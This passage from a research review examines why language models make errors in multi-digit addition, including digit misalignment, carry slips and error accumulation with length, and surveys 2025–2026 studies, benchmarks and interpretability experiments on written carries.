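The rate of misalignment errors followed the same periodic pattern in GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, which also seem to tokenize digits in groups of three. The pattern was absent in the Gemini and Gemma models, which seem to tokenize each digit separately. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o most often shifted an operand by three places, and the Gemini and Gemma models by one, which matches their apparent token sizes.

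Longer tokens may still help overall, since the models with single-digit tokens made more misalignment errors. But a model that first lined up the digits correctly should not do better at 12 digits than at 13. The pattern therefore suggests that the models have trouble finding the right digits, which could happen even if their method for adding a column and passing on the carry were sound.

### Why 19 percent of columns are risky

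A column is "risky" if its total is 9 or 10. The table shows how many of the 100 possible digit pairs make a column risky, with and without an incoming carry.

| Incoming carry | Pairs with a total of 9 | Pairs with a total of 10 | Risky pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 (digits sum to 9) | 9 (digits sum to 10) | 19 |
| 1 | 9 (digits sum to 8) | 10 (digits sum to 9) | 19 |

About 19 percent of the columns in random sums are therefore risky. Undecided columns, whose digits sum to 9, are always risky, but they make up only about half of this group. In 225+166=391, the tens column is risky but not undecided, because its digits sum to 8 and the incoming carry makes the total 9.

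This definition fits the noisy carry estimate that Wen and colleagues proposed for Qwen3-4B. Their carry potential lies between 0.9 and 1 exactly when the next column's total is 9, and between 1 and 1.1 exactly when it is 10, so the risky columns are the ones that bring the estimate within 0.1 of the carry threshold. The one-digit lookahead rule instead predicts mistakes only at undecided columns. Sorting the carry errors by whether the two digits sum to 9 would help decide between the two accounts, but Bie and colleagues did not do this.

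### Independent slips

Bie and colleagues propose a simple model of these errors. The language model gets every safe column right and makes a mistake at each risky column with the same probability p, regardless of what happened at the others. If a sum has n risky columns,

chance of no carry error = (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose p is 0.02. A sum with 10 risky columns, which is typical of numbers with about 53 digits, has a 0.98¹⁰, or 82 percent, chance of having no carry error. A sum of 100-digit numbers has about 19 risky columns, and the chance falls to 68 percent.

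To test whether slips are independent, they took sums with exactly 15 risky columns and left out any with other kinds of error. They chose p, the chance of a slip at each risky column, to match each language model's overall error rate on these sums, so the test was where the first mistake occurred. Independence predicts that the first mistake comes after exactly i correct risky columns with probability p(1 − p)ⁱ. The observed positions often came close to this pattern, especially for Gemma 3 27B, but several language models were less likely to slip at the last risky column than the formula predicts.

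This pattern suggests that the model follows a general procedure but carries it out unreliably. If it relied on a table of known sums, it would get some sums entirely right and others wrong from early on. A more realistic alternative is a procedure with gaps, such as one that always fails on 7+3 but handles 6+4. In random numbers, the pairs it fails on would appear at random positions, so the errors would again look independent. Checking whether errors recur on the same digit pairs would distinguish these gaps from occasional slips.

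Bie and colleagues did not test operand frequency either. Almost none of their longer operands can have appeared in training text, so these results cannot show whether models handle familiar numbers differently.

### Errors that build up with length

In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) argue that a constant error rate per written token fits the data poorly. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 on eight tasks, including addition, and let the models reason before answering. In their account, attention is slightly misdirected at every token, these small errors add up, and the model writes a wrong token once the total passes a threshold.

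Their formula has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate r and the number of directions in which the model can plausibly go wrong. With two such directions, it reduces to

accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

where c is the length of the operands. The table compares this formula with a constant error rate per digit. Both curves are set to the same accuracy at 100 digits, in percent.

| Digits | Constant error rate | Errors that build up |
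|---|---|---|
| 20 | 91 | 100 |
| 50 | 80 | 98 |
| 100 | 63 | 63 |
| 200 | 40 | 22 |

If errors build up, a model stays almost perfect for a while and then fails quickly. This is compatible with carry slips being independent, because Bie and colleagues held the number of risky columns fixed and looked only at carry errors. Misalignments could become more likely with length while carry slips stay at a constant rate.

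The formula fitted the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1 on ordinary addition but failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose accuracy rose and fell erratically as the numbers got longer. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that this model chooses different algorithms for different lengths. Its accuracy did follow the formula when they avoided the word "addition" in the prompt and told it to split the numbers into lists of digits and follow a set procedure, writing out every step.

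If they are right, the length of the operands determines which method the model uses to add. But differences in accuracy are the weakest grade of evidence for such a switch, and misaligned digits could explain them more simply. Most of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors in the Google study were misalignments, which might be more common at some lengths than at others. Splitting the numbers into separate digits would reduce these errors without changing how the model adds.

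### The models of late 2026

Newer models are far more reliable when they can reason first. On 31 October 2026, Mohsenvand (2026, *Sketchpad*) gave ten language models 20 random sums at each of five lengths. The table shows how many sums six of the models got exactly right without tools and with up to 32,768 tokens for reasoning and answer.

| Model | 10 digits | 30 digits | 100 digits | 300 digits | 1,000 digits |
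|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 | 20 | 20 | 18 | 19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 19 | 17 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 20 | 20 | 20 | 18 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 20 | 20 | 19 | 18 | 2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 20 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 18 | 12 | 8 | 1 | 0 |

The three leading models made no mistakes up to 100 digits, the full range of the Google study. A 1,000-digit sum has about 190 risky columns, so a model with a 2 percent chance of a carry slip in each one (p = 0.02) would get only about 2 percent of such sums right. GPT-6.1 Sol got 19 of 20 right. If a carry slip caused its one failure, its p would be about 0.0003.

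The scores at 1,000 digits partly reflect the token limit. DeepSeek-V4-Pro ran out of tokens on 17 of its 18 failures at that length, and Gemini 4 Argon on 8 of its 11. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 finished every answer well within the limit, and their wrong answers differed from the correct sum in 1 to 637 digits. A single carry error could explain the smallest of these differences. Mohsenvand did not sort the errors by type, so we don't know whether totals of 9 and 10 still cause the most errors.

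The improvement since 2025 also can't be attributed to the new models alone. Bie and colleagues asked for only the answer and did not report how much each model reasoned first, while Mohsenvand set reasoning to high for the leading models. A fair comparison would repeat the 2025 test on current models with reasoning turned off.

A transformer can add very reliably without written working if its weights are right. *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026) describes an AI agent that wrote an addition procedure directly into the weights of two small Qwen2.5 models. The modified model measures the length of the operands and uses it to fetch the two digits for the column it is writing, which prevents misalignment. All ten versions the agent produced correctly answered all 3,000 random test sums, at lengths from 1 to 30 digits, although the agent had been able to run the model only on sums of up to 12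 digits. A version trained in the ordinary way on the same practice material became less accurate as the numbers grew.

Even these ten versions can fail on a run of five to eight undecided columns, depending on the version. A test of this size would contain fewer than one such run on average. A procedure that follows carries across only a limited number of columns can therefore still get a perfect score on random sums.

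### Swapping a carry while everything else stays fixed

If written working makes models more reliable, the written carry may determine the next digit. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) examined this in three successive versions of the open model Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. Its developers fine-tuned it on example answers, then trained it on preferred answers, then used reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

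For the most controlled test, Dalton used pairs of four-digit sums such as 1232+2143=3375 and 1237+2148=3385. Both have 5 as their units digit, but only the second has a carry into the tens. The tens digits sum to 7 in both, so the carry changes the tens digit of the answer from 7 to 8 and affects nothing further left. The model received the column-by-column working up to that point, including a sentence that stated the incoming carry. Dalton then tried to exchange the carry between the two sums inside the model:

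1. Replace the activations at the last eight tokens before the tens calculation with those from the other sum.
2. Let the model continue.
3. Check whether the tens digit changes as the other carry requires, while all the other digits stay the same.

On 64 new pairs, this never produced the expected answer. A second method learned which part of the activations to swap. It produced the expected answer for 1.6 percent of pairs in the fine-tuned version and 12.5 percent in the final one, even though it swapped about half of the residual stream's dimensions. Probes had recovered some carry information from the activations, but pushing the activations along the probes' direction did not change the carry.

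These failures do not show that the model ignores the written carry. Dalton changed activations but left the original carry in the text. The main swap was at layer 27 of 32, so at later tokens the model could still get the original carry from the earlier layers. It could also recompute the carry from the operands.

### Hiding the written carry

Dalton also tested the text more directly by preventing later tokens from attending to particular sentences. All three versions continued from the same working, written by the final version. Hiding the sentence that applied the carry, such as "5 + 1 (carry) = 6", did about as much harm as hiding a random sentence. The sentence before it usually states the carry as well, so Dalton then hid both. The table shows the percentage of correct final answers.

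| Version | Nothing hidden | Two random sentences hidden | Both carry sentences hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | 92.9 | 89.3 | 57.1 |
| Preference-trained | 78.6 | 71.4 | 60.7 |
| Final | 92.9 | 78.6 | 53.6 |

The written carry sentences clearly matter, but hiding them also changed digits that the carry shouldn't affect, and the models failed to finish more often. Hiding them also removes column results and breaks the continuity of the calculation, so the drop can't be attributed to the carry alone. The sample was small, with at most 51 problems.

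Complete workings strongly influenced the models' answers. Dalton took ten workings in which the fine-tuned version had reached a wrong answer, on sums that both it and the final version could solve without working. After reading each working, the fine-tuned version repeated the wrong answer all ten times. The final version repeated it seven times and answered correctly three times. But these workings were complete up to the final answer, so a model could assemble the answer from the digits already written without using any carries.

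It is therefore still unknown whether a written carry controls the next digit for this model. Researchers could test this by changing "carry 1" to "carry 0" in an otherwise correct working and letting the model write the next column. If the new digit is one too small, the model is using the written carry, but if the digit is still correct, the model is working out the carry from the operands.

With written working, accuracy rose from 86.9 to 93.1 percent in the final version, while the other two versions showed no statistically significant change. This comparison includes only sums on which the model finished its answer both with and without working, and the final version often failed to finish.

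The final version was also less accurate when Dalton told it to write the units digit first, getting 56.9 percent of sums right, compared with 85.9 percent of other sums written in the usual order. Small models add better when trained to write the units digit first, but an instruction alone evidently doesn't give a model the same advantage.

### Why an algorithm can work on the page

To write the first digit of 246+155 directly, a model has to add all three columns in a single pass through a fixed number of layers. When it writes out its working, it can add the units and write down the carry before adding the tens.

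Writing also removes small errors. The carry potentials of 246+155 and 246+152 differ by only 0.03, so a noisy estimate can easily confuse them. In written working, the totals in the tens column are 10 and 9, a full unit apart. Once the model has written "carry 1", the next step starts from an exact symbol, however uncertain the choice was. Raju and Netrapalli describe this return to discrete tokens as a form of error correction. If the model writes the wrong token, however, later steps may use it as if it were correct.

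A model can therefore learn to write out the school method without using it inside a single prediction. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, explained a sum using the school method although it had added the numbers differently. When a model does write out the method, it still has to find the right digits at every step, which gets harder as the working gets longer.

Mohsenvand built a system that removes this difficulty. *Sketchpad* uses Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small model, with extra training on single steps of arithmetic. For each column of an addition, an ordinary program gives the model an image of three cells containing the incoming carry and the two digits. The model outputs the column total, and the program writes it down and moves to the next column. The model receives only those three cells, so here the written carry does control the next digit.

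There are only 2 × 11 × 11 = 242 possible images for addition, counting blank cells. Mohsenvand checked all of them and proved that a model that handles every image correctly will also get sums of any length right, provided the program runs its steps correctly. The system solved all 100 test sums, including those with 1,000 digits. It combines a small table with a general procedure, but the program carries out part of that procedure.

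When a model writes out its working, it can ordinarily look back at everything it has written. Mohsenvand proved that in this setting no finite set of tests can guarantee correct answers at every length, because a model can pass them all and still fail on a longer sum.
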